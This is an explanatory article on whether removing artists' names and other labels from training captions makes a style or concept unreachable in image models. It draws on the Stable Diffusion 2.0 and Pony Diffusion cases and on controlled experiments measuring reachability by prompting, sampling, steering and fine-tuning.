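# Does removing identifying labels from training data make a capability unreachable?

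## What a label does, and what "unreachable" means

Label removal means deleting or replacing the words that identify material in an AI model's training data while keeping the material itself. A label here is any name, tag, caption word, source marker or topic marker attached to a training example. Label removal appeals to developers who want a model to learn from a body of work without giving users a word to request it. It is unclear whether this works, because a model can learn patterns that have no label in the training data.

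Suppose a company trains an image generator on 200 million captioned pictures, including 2,000 by one living illustrator. The company keeps all 2,000 but deletes the illustrator's name from every caption. A user who later asks for a harbour and adds the illustrator's name gets a harbour in no particular style. Deleting the name therefore removes a common way to request a style. In *Stylebreeder* (2024), a collection of users' prompts and images, the illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov's name appears in 208,000 prompts and the game artist Akihiko Yoshida's in 81,000. But the model was still trained on the 2,000 pictures, and its weights still reflect them.

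### Where labels enter training

Text-to-image models of the diffusion type learn by repairing damaged pictures. The training program mixes random noise into a picture, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. A component called the text encoder first turns the caption into numbers that the image generator can use. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, use a standard form of the training loss, which with a caption included is the average of

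‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

where ε is the noise, x_t the noisy picture, t the noise level, y the caption and ε_θ the network's prediction.

The caption y is only an input, so deleting a name from it doesn't change the training target, and every error in the illustrator's line or palette still adds to the loss. The deletion changes only the evidence the network has for avoiding those errors. When the noise is light, the style is visible in x_t and the network can continue it without a caption. When the noise is heavy, x_t carries little information, so the network has to rely on the caption. Without the name, it can only spread its prediction over all the styles in which people paint harbours at dusk.

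A diffusion model generates output by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the training caption. Giving the model an input that selects which kind of output it produces is called conditioning. Diffusion models commonly learn to work with an empty caption too. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual sampling procedure, which combines a prediction that uses the prompt with one that uses an empty prompt. Samples from the empty prompt alone come from everything the model has learned, labelled or not. A target's base rate is how often it appears when the user hasn't asked for it in the prompt.

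Developers increasingly choose whether names appear in training captions. Captions scraped from the web are short and noisy, and the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that the industry now uses vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text, to write new ones. *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of 100 million images, uses machine-written captions in place of source metadata and alt text, where a credit line would normally appear. *Lens* (2026) instead instructs its captioner to include well-known landmarks, celebrities and characters. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) gives its captioner each picture's metadata so that it names people and places correctly, and occasionally trains on the original metadata text too. Removing labels from the captions of a system like that, but not from the metadata, would leave some labels in the training data.

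The text encoder may also leak information that was removed from the captions. Z-Image uses Qwen3-4B, a separately pretrained language model, and keeps its weights frozen. Such an encoder may place an artist's name near words for the artist's country, period and subjects even if no caption in the image dataset contains the name. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) wanted an image model with no knowledge of paintings, so they used BERT, which had learned only from text, instead of the common encoder CLIP, which had learned from pictures too.

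Language models learn by predicting each word of a document from the words before it, so a byline or source tag is part of the text and gives context for everything that follows. Without the byline, the model loses that context, but correctly inferring the author or genre from the prose still improves its later predictions. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory on this mechanism. In its example, encyclopedia biographies usually run from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt that states Einstein's nationality and then Gandhi's leads the model to complete a line about Marie Curie with hers, although the prompt never contains the word "nationality".

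### Four interventions that people confuse

Label removal differs from three other measures in what the model has seen and in when the developer acts.

| Intervention | When it happens | Content in training? | Label in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label removal | Before training | Yes | No |
| Data filtering | Before training | No | Usually not |
| Unlearning | After training | Yes | Usually |
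| Refusal training | After training | Yes | Usually |

Data filtering removes the content itself, so the illustrator's 2,000 pictures never reach the model. Researchers often call retraining without the data the "gold standard" of removal. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) accept that retraining keeps the deleted examples from influencing the weights, but point out that it doesn't guarantee anything about outputs. A model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something resembling him, because generative models combine what they learned from other data.

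Unlearning, in the loose sense common in the literature, means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* for a much stricter definition, under which a method must take a model trained on a dataset D, with a precisely specified part F to forget, and produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained on D without F. Many methods published as unlearning don't meet this definition, such as those that make certain outputs less likely or scramble the model's internal response to certain questions.

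Refusal training teaches a model to decline. Yoon and colleagues treat it as a matter of policy, since it changes how readily the model answers and gives no assurance about what the model knows. A model that refuses has typically recognised the request, whereas label removal is meant to keep the model from ever connecting the request with the content.

### The hidden-factor formula

A short formula separates the two things that deleting a label might affect:

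p(x|c) = Σ_z p(z|c) p(x|z)

In this formula, c is the prompt, x is the output, and z is a hidden factor, meaning a property of the data, such as an artist's style, that a model can learn whether or not a label names it. p(z|c) is the probability that the prompt selects a given factor, and p(x|z) is the distribution of outputs once the factor is fixed. Multiplying the two and summing over all factors gives the probability of each output for that prompt. The formula simplifies one in Xie and colleagues, who let the output depend on the prompt as well as on the hidden factor. In a real image model, the prompt would also determine the picture's subject, such as a harbour.

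A label raises the odds that a prompt selects a particular style, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. The odds of selecting the illustrator's style equal the base odds multiplied, for each word in the prompt, by the ratio of that word's frequency in captions of the style to its frequency in other captions. This treats the words as independent once the style is fixed, which is only roughly true. The illustrator made 1 in 100,000 of the pictures. If the name appears in every caption of those pictures and in one in ten million of the other captions, including it in the prompt multiplies the odds by ten million, raising them to about 100 to 1.

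When the company deletes the name from every caption, it removes that multiplier, but other words can still raise the odds. If "lighthouse" is 20 times as common in captions of this illustrator's pictures as elsewhere, and "thick outlines" is 50 times as common, a prompt with both raises the odds a thousandfold, to about 1 in 100. So the deletion removes by far the strongest way of raising p(z|c) but leaves weaker ones. It doesn't necessarily remove p(x|z), which the model learned from the pictures.

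The same division appears in research on concept erasure, which is unlearning applied to an image model, usually to remove one named style, object or person. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes "guidance-based avoidance", which diverts a model from a concept it can still generate and resembles lowering p(z|c), from "destruction-based removal", which makes the concept itself improbable and resembles damaging p(x|z). After editing with one method, UCE, the erased concept appeared in 4.4% of images when the prompt named it. It appeared in 71.2% with textual inversion, which finds an artificial word from a few example images without changing the model. Gradient ascent, a method closer to destruction-based removal, kept the concept at 0.6% in both tests. This is some evidence that the artificial word was not supplying the concept by itself,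 though the gradient-ascent model had also become noticeably worse at drawing unrelated things.

All of this assumes that the model has learned the style as something separable, which it may not have. If the illustrator painted only harbours, the model may have learned "this kind of harbour picture", with style and subject fused. If the illustrator works much like forty contemporaries, the model may have one factor for the whole group. In either case, no prompt can select the style alone, because the sum contains no z for it. The proof by Xie and colleagues needs a similar condition, called distinguishability. The examples in a prompt must differ enough from what any rival concept would produce to outweigh the errors that the prompt's unusual format introduces. Leaving words out of captions can itself cause the fusion. In controlled experiments reported in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*,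 Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) masked the word "red" in captions of red triangles, and the model began to treat redness as part of being a triangle.

### Reachable by what method?

Psychologists distinguish competence, the possession of an ability, from performance, its use on a given occasion. Park and colleagues apply this distinction to generative models and define a capability independently of how anyone prompts for it. That definition suits the question of what a model has learned, but it doesn't give an evaluator a quantity to measure. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues define a measurable counterpart, reachability, as the proportion of images generated with a stated method M that contain the target.

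Under that definition, a claim that a capability is "unreachable" is incomplete unless it specifies M. The same model can score very differently on two methods, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on all of ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million photographs sorted into classes, and tested it on the 869 classes they chose to treat as restricted. It produced the right class in 67% of images when the prompt named the class, and in 32.3% when the prompt only described it ("a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybug).

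Elicitation means any method of getting a model to show an ability, from prompting to retraining. The methods that matter for unlabelled content can be roughly ordered by how much access they require.

| Method | What the user needs | How it can work |
|---|---|---|
| The name | A text box | Selects the factor through its label |
| Other words | A text box and an idea of what the target looks like | Selects the factor through words left in the captions |
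| Repeated sampling | Many outputs and a way to recognise the target | Waits for the factor to come up by chance |
| Learned inputs | Example images and access to the model's internals | Selects the factor through an input nobody could type |
| Changed weights | Example images and the ability to train the model | Alters both the selection and what the model can draw |

Learned inputs include textual inversion and steering, which adds a learned vector to the model's internal activity. Changing the weights usually means light fine-tuning, which is further training on little data, often through a small add-on called a LoRA. A company that offers its model only through a website can withhold both learned inputs and weight changes. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can use all five methods. A style may therefore be unreachable for the website's users but reachable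 for people who download the same model.

### What repeated sampling costs

Sampling works without the name or a good description. If the target has base rate q, it first appears after 1/q draws on average, or about 100,000 draws for a style that appears once in 100,000 outputs. The wait varies a lot. The chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which for this style is about 63% at 100,000 draws and reaches 95% only at about 300,000.

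Computing time is hardly an obstacle at this rate. The fast version of *Z-Image* makes a picture in under a second on an H800, a data-centre chip that rents for about $2 an hour. At one second each, 100,000 pictures take 28 hours and cost about $56. At a base rate of one in a billion, the same calculation gives roughly 32 years of chip time and $560,000, so whether computing time is an obstacle depends on how small q is.

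Recognition is the harder part, because someone has to know the illustrator's work well enough to spot it. Checking the pictures at one second each would also take 28 hours. A program could sort them, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the other pictures, it would return about a thousand false matches for each real one. Building the program also requires examples of the style, and someone who has those could use learned inputs instead of sampling. Sampling is more practical when combined with a description. If the right words raise the odds to 1 in 100, the search takes 100 pictures on average.

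The base rate has to be measured, because later training can change it. Without that change, a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would show the illustrator's style in 1 of every 100,000 outputs from an empty prompt. Z-Image's developers, for example, narrow the model's output towards polished images after the main training, and compensate by giving extra weight to rare subjects and particular artistic styles. A developer who generates 1,000 pictures and finds none in the style can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 pictures, with none in the style.

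### Why a recovery claim needs a control model

If one of these methods produces the illustrator's style, the ability may already have been in the model, or the method may have added it. The most direct way to tell is to apply the same method to a control model, a comparable model that never saw the content. Only the difference between the two models' results counts as recovery.

Even plain descriptions need this check, since a model could assemble thick outlines and flat colour from other people's pictures. Rajan and colleagues had a suitable comparison. Their generator trained without the restricted classes produced the right class from a description in 2.8% of images, against the 32.3% of the generator that had seen them. Most of the success therefore came from having seen the pictures. (Both generators learned from labelled images, so the result bears on the method of testing and leaves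 open what label removal does.)

The danger is much greater with fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues trained an image model on about 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar art. In a manual check of 10,000 of the remaining images, 71 had some artistic content, mostly sculptures and logos, and none were paintings. They then fitted a small add-on for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred the style of the results to that of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a great deal of art and was prompted with the artist's name. In a related test of restyling existing pictures, the same kind of add-on worked about equally well on the photographs-only model and on Stable Diffusion. So if someone fine-tuned our hypothetical company's model on twenty of the illustrator's pictures and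 got the style back, that would show very little about what the company's training had left in the model.

Some researchers use relearning speed to test whether knowledge remains, assuming that a model relearns hidden knowledge faster than it learns something new. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that a number of training steps can't be interpreted without a baseline. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) provides one for a network trained on an artificial grammar. The experiment used fine-tuning to suppress some of the grammar's rules, then compared how long the network took to relearn them with how long the same network took to learn them from a random start. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning was slower because training first had to undo the suppression, so slow relearning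 is poor evidence that knowledge is gone.

Training a second large model is expensive, and Deeb and Roger found a cheaper design for testing facts. They took facts that a language model was supposed to have unlearned and that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrained the model on some of these facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the rest returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, though the retraining could hardly have taught the model those facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a similar return of forgotten answers after fine-tuning on questions of the same form about different people and things. This design does not work for an artist's style, because whatever a model learns from half of the illustrator's pictures also applies to the other half. Showing that fine-tuning recovered a style rather than taught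 it therefore still requires the second model.

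## Two image models in which artists' names stopped working

Users of two image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Pony Diffusion V6, found that typing an artist's name had little or no effect. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, and the company's founder denied singling out artists and blamed a new text encoder. The developer of Pony Diffusion V6, a community-made model for cartoon and anime characters, openly deleted artists' names from the training captions. Neither case includes a control model, so neither can show whether the styles stayed in the weights.

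### Who or what removed Greg Rutkowski?

Greg Rutkowski paints fantasy scenes, and users of the first Stable Diffusion versions added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to all sorts of prompts. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still uses the phrase as its stock example of the practice. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the phrase no longer produced his style. "What did you do to Greg," one user asked in a complaint quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022).

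One explanation, given in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, is that Stability AI removed famous modern artists' names from the labels but kept their work. The article cites no source for this, and it also offers a second explanation, that the encoder failed to associate images with names.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he said the company had neither restricted prompts with artists' names nor removed the artists' works from the data. He said the names stopped working because the company had switched from CLIP, OpenAI's text encoder, to OpenCLIP, a replacement from LAION, which also assembled Stable Diffusion's training images. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote.

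Mostaque had a stake in how the change looked. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits lay behind the change, and noted that Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss that possibility. Taken literally, the denials also cover prompts and pictures but not captions. A legal motive would fit either explanation, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

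Later measurements suggest that artists' names were not deleted wholesale. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used version 2.1, which Stability AI built from 2.0, to generate paintings in the styles of 96 artists. They scored each image by its similarity to the artist's real work. Imitations of Georges Seurat and the modern painter Leonid Afremov scored high, while those of Rutkowski and the fantasy artist Ruan Jia scored low.

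Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, looked for the number of training pictures at which a model starts to imitate an artist. They counted pictures in LAION's public data whose captions named the artist, checked them with a style classifier, and generated 1,000 images per artist. Among 400 modern artists, version 2.1's imitation jumped at about 241 pictures. That dependence on the count would be odd if Stability AI had stripped all those names before training. Neither experiment rules out that the company removed a short list of names.

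Somepalli and colleagues suspected instead that Stability AI had left Rutkowski's pictures out of the training data or made the model unlearn them. They relied partly on a press report that contradicts Mostaque. Their test can't show whether they were right, because every prompt used the artist's name. A model would score low if it had never been trained on the paintings, or if it had learned the style but couldn't produce it from the name.

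### How a new encoder can disconnect a name

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions to judge how well a caption describes an image. If its training data contains many Rutkowski paintings captioned with his name, the numbers it produces for the name come to reflect how the paintings look. Those numbers are similar to the ones for other descriptions of dramatic fantasy art and different from the ones for other painters' names, so an image generator that receives them has less to learn about his style. *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2* (O'Connor, 2022) attributes the weaker styles in version 2 to the loss of this advantage, because CLIP's data had contained more artists than LAION's.

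Training the image generator doesn't change the text encoder, OpenCLIP, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* describes as fixed. If Rutkowski's name had rarely appeared in OpenCLIP's training data, the encoder would keep producing the same uninformative numbers for it, however many of his paintings the image generator was trained on.

The hypothetical illustrator's name raised the odds of selecting the style to about 100 to 1. Suppose the company switches to an encoder that gives almost the same numbers for this name and for many other names, which together appear in 1% of the other captions. The image generator can no longer distinguish the names, so the multiplier falls from ten million to 100 and the odds fall to about 1 in 1,000, even though the pictures and captions are unchanged. In the hidden-factor formula, p(z|c) has fallen sharply for that name, while p(x|z) may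 be as good as before.

Verma and colleagues' results fit this account. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, which use CLIP, began to imitate classical artists at about 112 training pictures per artist and modern artists at about 198. Version 2.1 needed about 185 for classical artists and 241 for modern ones. Verma and colleagues suspect that the change of encoder explains the difference, and they found nearly identical thresholds for politicians' faces across all five version 1 models, which all use CLIP. But version 2.1 was also trained on a larger, multilingual collection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

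Their study also includes a case in which the encoder linked two spellings of a name. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 training pictures under that spelling, well below the threshold for celebrities, yet version 1.1 produced a much better likeness of her than of people with similar counts. Another 12,177 pictures used the spelling "Thandie". The encoder gave the two spellings nearly identical numbers, with a similarity of 0.96 out of 1, so the model could use what it had learned under one spelling when given the other.

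### What version 2.1 and a LoRA added

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022, with the same encoder as version 2.0. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced that the new version "brings back many of the old prompts" and credited more data, more training and a looser filter. The filter for version 2.0 had excluded any picture that an automatic classifier rated more than 10% likely to be adult content, which removed many harmless pictures, especially of people. For most of the extra training, Stability AI raised the cutoff to 98%.

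Some prompts recovered without a new encoder, so the encoder was probably not the only cause of the loss. Missing pictures or too little training seem to have caused part of it, and to that extent version 2.0 was a case of accidental data filtering.

Rutkowski's name recovered much less. O'Connor ran the same prompt through versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 and judged that 2.1 still fell short of 1.5, consistent with the low score Somepalli and colleagues measured. O'Connor also found that version 2.0 could still make stylised pictures from descriptions that named no artist, although version 1.5 again did better. These were informal comparisons of a few images, and a stylised fantasy picture does not necessarily resemble Rutkowski's work. It seems most likely that the encoder weakened the name's effect, but nobody has shown how much of his style the model retained.

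In 2023 a user called Lykon published a LoRA, trained on example pictures, that restored the style. Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed* quotes Lykon on the result: "This isn't perfect but it's close enough." Anyone with the weights and some of the paintings could therefore get close to the style again, but this does not show that Stable Diffusion 2 had retained the style, since a LoRA can also add one that was absent from the model's training data.

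### Pony Diffusion V6

In the Pony Diffusion case, the removal of artists' names from the labels is undisputed. *Pony Diffusion V6*, the description by its developer, PurpleSmartAI, reports a training set of about 2.6 million images and states that "artists' names have been removed". Every image kept its other tags, and about half also had detailed captions. PurpleSmartAI also ran an opt-in and opt-out programme for artists and filtered the source data accordingly. V6 therefore combined label removal with some data filtering, so a user who fails to get a particular style can't tell which of the two was responsible.

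V6 is almost the reverse of Stable Diffusion 2.0 as Mostaque described it. PurpleSmartAI made V6 by further training SDXL, a later Stability AI model that still uses OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts. V6 therefore began with an encoder that had been trained on text containing many artists' names, and was then trained on 2.6 million images whose captions contained none. SDXL may also have already linked some names to styles. Deleting names from the new captions doesn't directly erase those links, though so much further training could weaken them.

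The developer, who goes by AstraliteHeart, explained the decision in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, saying the model was meant to encourage creativity and not to replicate other people's styles. AstraliteHeart also acknowledged that a model without artists' names is at "a considerable disadvantage", because a name improves the general quality of a picture and keeps its theme consistent. V6 offered written style descriptions instead, which AstraliteHeart thought worked adequately but had limits. More advanced methods of style control did worse than expected.

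Users made LoRAs to supply the missing styles, and AstraliteHeart pointed to one very popular collection of them as proof of the demand. Equestria Daily's *The AI Warnings Continue* (2024) reported that LoRA makers had copied the styles of about 25 artists in the pony fan community, using roughly 20 to 100 pictures for each. It put the training time at between an hour and half a day on a gaming graphics card. With the labels removed, a user needed a set of pictures and some computing time to reproduce an artist's style, instead of just a name. Once someone had shared a LoRA, though, other users only had to download it.

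As evidence, these LoRAs have the same weakness as Lykon's. V6's pseudo-signatures are more informative about what the model learned without names. PurpleSmartAI warns that the model sometimes adds them to its pictures, and that users have trouble getting rid of them even when they ask the model to leave them out. Deleting the artists' names from the captions left the signatures in the training pictures, and the model learned that drawings tend to have them. This doesn't show that V6 can reproduce any one artist's signature or style.

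### Machine-made style groups in V7

For V7, which PurpleSmartAI released in 2025, AstraliteHeart wanted to restore control over style without restoring artists' names. *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* explains the method. The developers first trained a network to recognise which artist had made each picture. To do this, the network had to convert pictures into lists of numbers, with similar styles close together. The developers used those numbers to sort all the training pictures into 2,048 groups, then discarded the groups with too little variety, leaving about 1,800. They then added the numbered tag of the nearest group to each picture's caption.

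These tags are new labels, even though they contain no names. The artists' identities shaped them, since the sorting network learned from who had drawn what. The primer describes each group as a "superartist" that conveys the feel of several artists without letting users replicate any single one.

How well that works depends on who is in each group. V7 trained on about 10 million pictures, or roughly 5,600 per group. If an artist had 2,000 pictures, all in one average group, they would make up more than a third of it, and the group's tag would almost be a label for that artist. Discarding groups with little variety reduces this risk. Artists also often work in several styles, which the method can place in different groups, and this reduces the risk too.

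The tags turned out weaker than planned. *Long path to V7 and beyond*, the developer's retrospective, calls their effect limited and describes "prompt locking", in which an ordinary word forces a style that no tag can override. "Portrait", for example, forced a photographic look. V7 had also replaced CLIP with T5, an encoder trained on text alone, and the developer suspects that this contributed, along with insufficient training and problems in the captions. The labels were in the training data but often failed to control the style, so an encoder change may have weakened style control for a second time. However, one user in the discussion *Feedback after release* called the tags very powerful and complained mainly that nobody had published a list of what each number meant.

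### Deleting a label and replacing it with a code

That complaint points to a difference between deleting a label and replacing it with a code. To a model in training, a name is a sequence of characters that appears alongside certain pictures. If a company replaces the illustrator's name with the same invented code in all 2,000 captions, the code selects the style about as well as the name did. Replacing a name removes the label only if the new words no longer identify the material.

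The running example gives the odds for several replacements, assuming that the encoder can tell the words apart and that the model reproduces the proportions in its training data.

| What the captions contain instead of the name | Odds that a prompt with those words selects the style |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000, the base odds |
| A general word, such as "illustration", also found in 10% of other captions | About 1 in 10,000 |
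| A group tag shared with 3,600 pictures by other artists | About 5 to 9 |
| A code used only for this illustrator | At least 100 to 1, as with the name |

A code lacks the head start that CLIP can give a famous name. The encoder was never trained on the code paired with a picture, so the image generator has to learn its meaning entirely from the 2,000 captions. A real name that rarely appeared in the encoder's training data is in much the same position, which may be why version 2.1 needed more pictures per artist but still learned many of the artists.

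Secrecy protects a coded style, and it depends on how many codes a user would have to try. V7's numbered tags are public, and at one picture per second a user could sample all 1,800 groups in half an hour. A code of ten random letters has about 140 trillion possibilities, far too many to try. But anyone who has seen the training captions can call up the style with even a long code, and if one person publishes the code, every user can do the same.

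## What image models learn when captions leave something out

Nobody has trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 or Pony Diffusion V6 both with and without artists' names in the captions. Researchers have made that kind of comparison with small artificial datasets, in which they control every picture and every word of its caption. The two experiments closest to the question seem to disagree. In 2024, one team used strong prompts to bring out an ability that ordinary prompts often failed to bring out, but in 2025 another team could hardly select a property missing from the captions, even with steering. The number of labels each team removed explains much of the difference.

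### Fifty-four kinds of picture

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated pictures of two coloured shapes on a black background, with one shape partly covering the other. Each shape is a circle, a triangle or a square, and the two have different colours, chosen from red, green and blue. The dataset contains 1,000 pictures of each of the 54 possible combinations. A full caption names both colours and both shapes, as in "a red triangle behind a green square".

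The small diffusion models trained on this dataset with full captions drew the requested combination in more than 90% of images. Steering did about equally well. This method fits a vector to example pictures of the target and adds it to the encoded prompt.

The team then deleted words from every caption, left the pictures unchanged, and trained new models. The table shows some of the versions. Its last two columns, which follow from the design of the dataset, give the number of combinations that fit each caption and the chance of picking a particular one of them at random.

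| What the captions name | Example | Combinations that fit | Chance of a given one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four properties | "a red triangle behind a green square" | 1 | Certain |
| All but the back colour | "a triangle behind a green square" | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| All but the back shape | "a red shape behind a green square" | 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Front colour and shape | "a green square" | 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Front shape | "a square" | 18 | 1 in 18 |
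| Nothing | An empty caption | 54 | 1 in 54 |

The researchers tested each model on ten target combinations, using prompts that described the whole target. The models usually got the properties named in their training captions right but performed close to chance on the unnamed ones. Steering did slightly better than prompting in every version. When the captions named fewer than two properties, average accuracy fell below 30%.

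Chance in those versions is only 1 in 18 or 1 in 54, so steering could have scored several times higher than chance and still stayed under 30%. The experiment is strong evidence that steering gives no reliable control over an unnamed property, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

When only the back shape's colour was missing, the captions still named the front shape's colour, so the models learned what "red" and "green" meant for the front shape. But a prompt for "a red triangle behind a green square" produced a back shape of more or less random colour, because nothing in training had linked a colour word to the back shape.

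The team repeated the test on 16,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, with 4,000 each of men with hats, men without hats, women with hats and women without hats. When the captions left out either the hat or the gender, the models produced the requested combination about 50% of the time. When the captions left out both, the rate was about 25%. Random choice between two equally common groups, or among four, would give the same rates.

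### What "near chance" means for a user

Near-chance accuracy means that a user can't choose the property, though the model may still draw it. If the captions for the faces never mention hats, the training images still include 8,000 hats, so the omission may affect only the p(z|c) part of the hidden-factor formula.

If the outputs of the model trained with empty captions match the proportions in its training data, a blue circle behind a red triangle appears about once in 54 draws. The chance of seeing at least one is 64% after 54 draws and reaches 95% after about 160. A person could look through 160 tiny pictures in a few minutes, so repeated sampling can easily find this combination even though no prompt can select it. The illustrator's style, at one picture in 100,000, takes about 2,000 times as many draws. No prompt can select either target, but the work needed to find one by sampling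 depends on how rare it is among the outputs.

The effects of leaving out properties also multiply. Leaving out the back colour doubles the number of draws needed, and leaving out the back shape triples it, so leaving out both multiplies it by six. Any word that remains in the captions reduces the number.

All of this depends on the outputs matching the training proportions, which an average score can't establish. A model that put hats on half of its faces would succeed on 50% of requests for a hat and 50% of requests for a bare head. A model that put a hat on every face would also average 50%, because it would succeed on every request for a hat and none for a bare head. The second model would never produce a bare head, however many images were sampled. Telling the two models apart requires counting how many of their faces have hats.

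### Do the outputs keep the training proportions?

In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with text-to-video models that have 800 million parameters, over 200 times as many as the 3.7 million in the coloured-shapes models. Their videos show one to three letters, in ten possible colours and three sizes, moving across a nearly black background. The captions describe each letter's appearance, its start and end positions, and its direction and speed.

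In one experiment, the team deleted one property from every caption. For each missing property, they trained four models from different random starts and compared the proportions in the generated videos with those in the training data. They measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the proportions match. It averaged 0.099 when colour was missing, 0.029 for size and 0.006 for direction.

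The training data contained the ten colours in equal numbers. The divergence would be 0.099 if one colour rose from 10% of the letters to about a quarter and the other nine shared the rest equally. Each of those nine would then make up about 8%, so a user who wanted one of them would need about 12 draws on average instead of 10. But under one common way of calculating the divergence, the value would be roughly the same if one colour vanished and the others took its place. The average divergence therefore suggests that users can still get most unnamed colours by sampling repeatedly, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular colour.

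The favoured colours also differed between random starts, even though the videos and captions were the same. A base rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

Direction kept its proportions for a different reason. The captions no longer stated the direction, but they still gave each letter's start and end positions, which largely determine it. A prompt could therefore still set the direction by giving those positions, much as "lighthouse" and "thick outlines" could partly stand in for the illustrator's name.

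### Rare concepts that keep their labels

The results are very different when a concept is rare but labelled. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues restored the full captions and reduced the number of pictures with a particular property, such as a red shape at the back. Reachability fell slowly until the property appeared in about 1% of the dataset, or roughly 540 pictures, and then dropped sharply. Below that point, steering generally held up better than prompting.

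They also removed every picture with a square in front. Prompting then failed, but steering still produced the target, a red triangle behind a green square, in more than half of the images. When the captions instead left out the front shape, steering scored close to prompting, which was near chance, even though the dataset contained about 18,000 pictures with a square in front.

In this setting, steering was better at producing something the model had never seen than something it had seen 18,000 times without a label. This is probably because the captions in the first dataset still specified the front shape whenever it was a circle or a triangle. The network therefore learned to take the front shape from its text input, and a steering vector could push that input towards a square. In the other dataset, the text never determined the front shape, so changing the text input had little effect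 on it.

The 1% threshold shouldn't be applied to real image generators. The illustrator's pictures make up only 0.001% of the hypothetical company's data. Yet Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion started to imitate modern artists at around 200 to 240 pictures each, even though its training set was far larger than the set of coloured shapes. The number of labelled examples may matter more than their share of the data.

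Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model often failed to draw a beaker. The word "beaker" appears in about 52,000 captions in a collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The team fitted a steering vector to 200 pictures of beakers, and the vector turned some unrelated images into beakers.

The same method worked poorly for a person walking left. "Walking" appears in more than 3.45 million captions, but "walking left" appears in only 431 and "walking right" in 585. Steering with 200 pictures of people walking left often changed nothing. Sometimes it turned the person left, and sometimes right. The model could draw both directions, but the team couldn't reliably choose between them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team describes what they saw in 50 images per concept without giving a success rate, and some captions may describe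 direction in other words.

### Removing half of the labels

Park and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2024, but on a different question, whether a model can combine a known colour with a known shape. They trained small models on only red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and then requested a blue triangle. They deleted the colour label from a chosen share of the red triangles and left the labels on all the circles.

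When half of the red triangles were unlabelled, ordinary prompts for a blue triangle still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps. Stronger prompts reached full accuracy in all five runs after about 1,000 steps. The models could therefore make blue triangles well before ordinary prompts reliably produced them.

These models took colour as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, and the team made stronger prompts by moving those numbers beyond the values used in training. If training represented blue as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), for example, a stronger prompt might use (0.15, 0.15, 0.85). The team tried five strengths and reported the best result. Someone with only a text box can't normally strengthen a prompt this way, because typing "very blue" doesn't necessarily move the encoded prompt in the same direction.

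This kind of prompt can only amplify a connection the network has already learned. Half of the red triangles and all of the circles still had a colour label, so the network learned that its colour input affects colour. When Aparicio Rodriguez's team deleted a property from every caption, the network learned no such connection for that property.

The two teams' tests on faces support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues trained a model on fully labeled images, none of which showed a woman with a hat. Ordinary prompts failed to produce one throughout 2 million training steps, but altering the model's internal representation of the prompt worked. In the other team's test, the training data included 4,000 images of women with hats, but no caption mentioned hats. Neither prompts nor steering did much better than chance.

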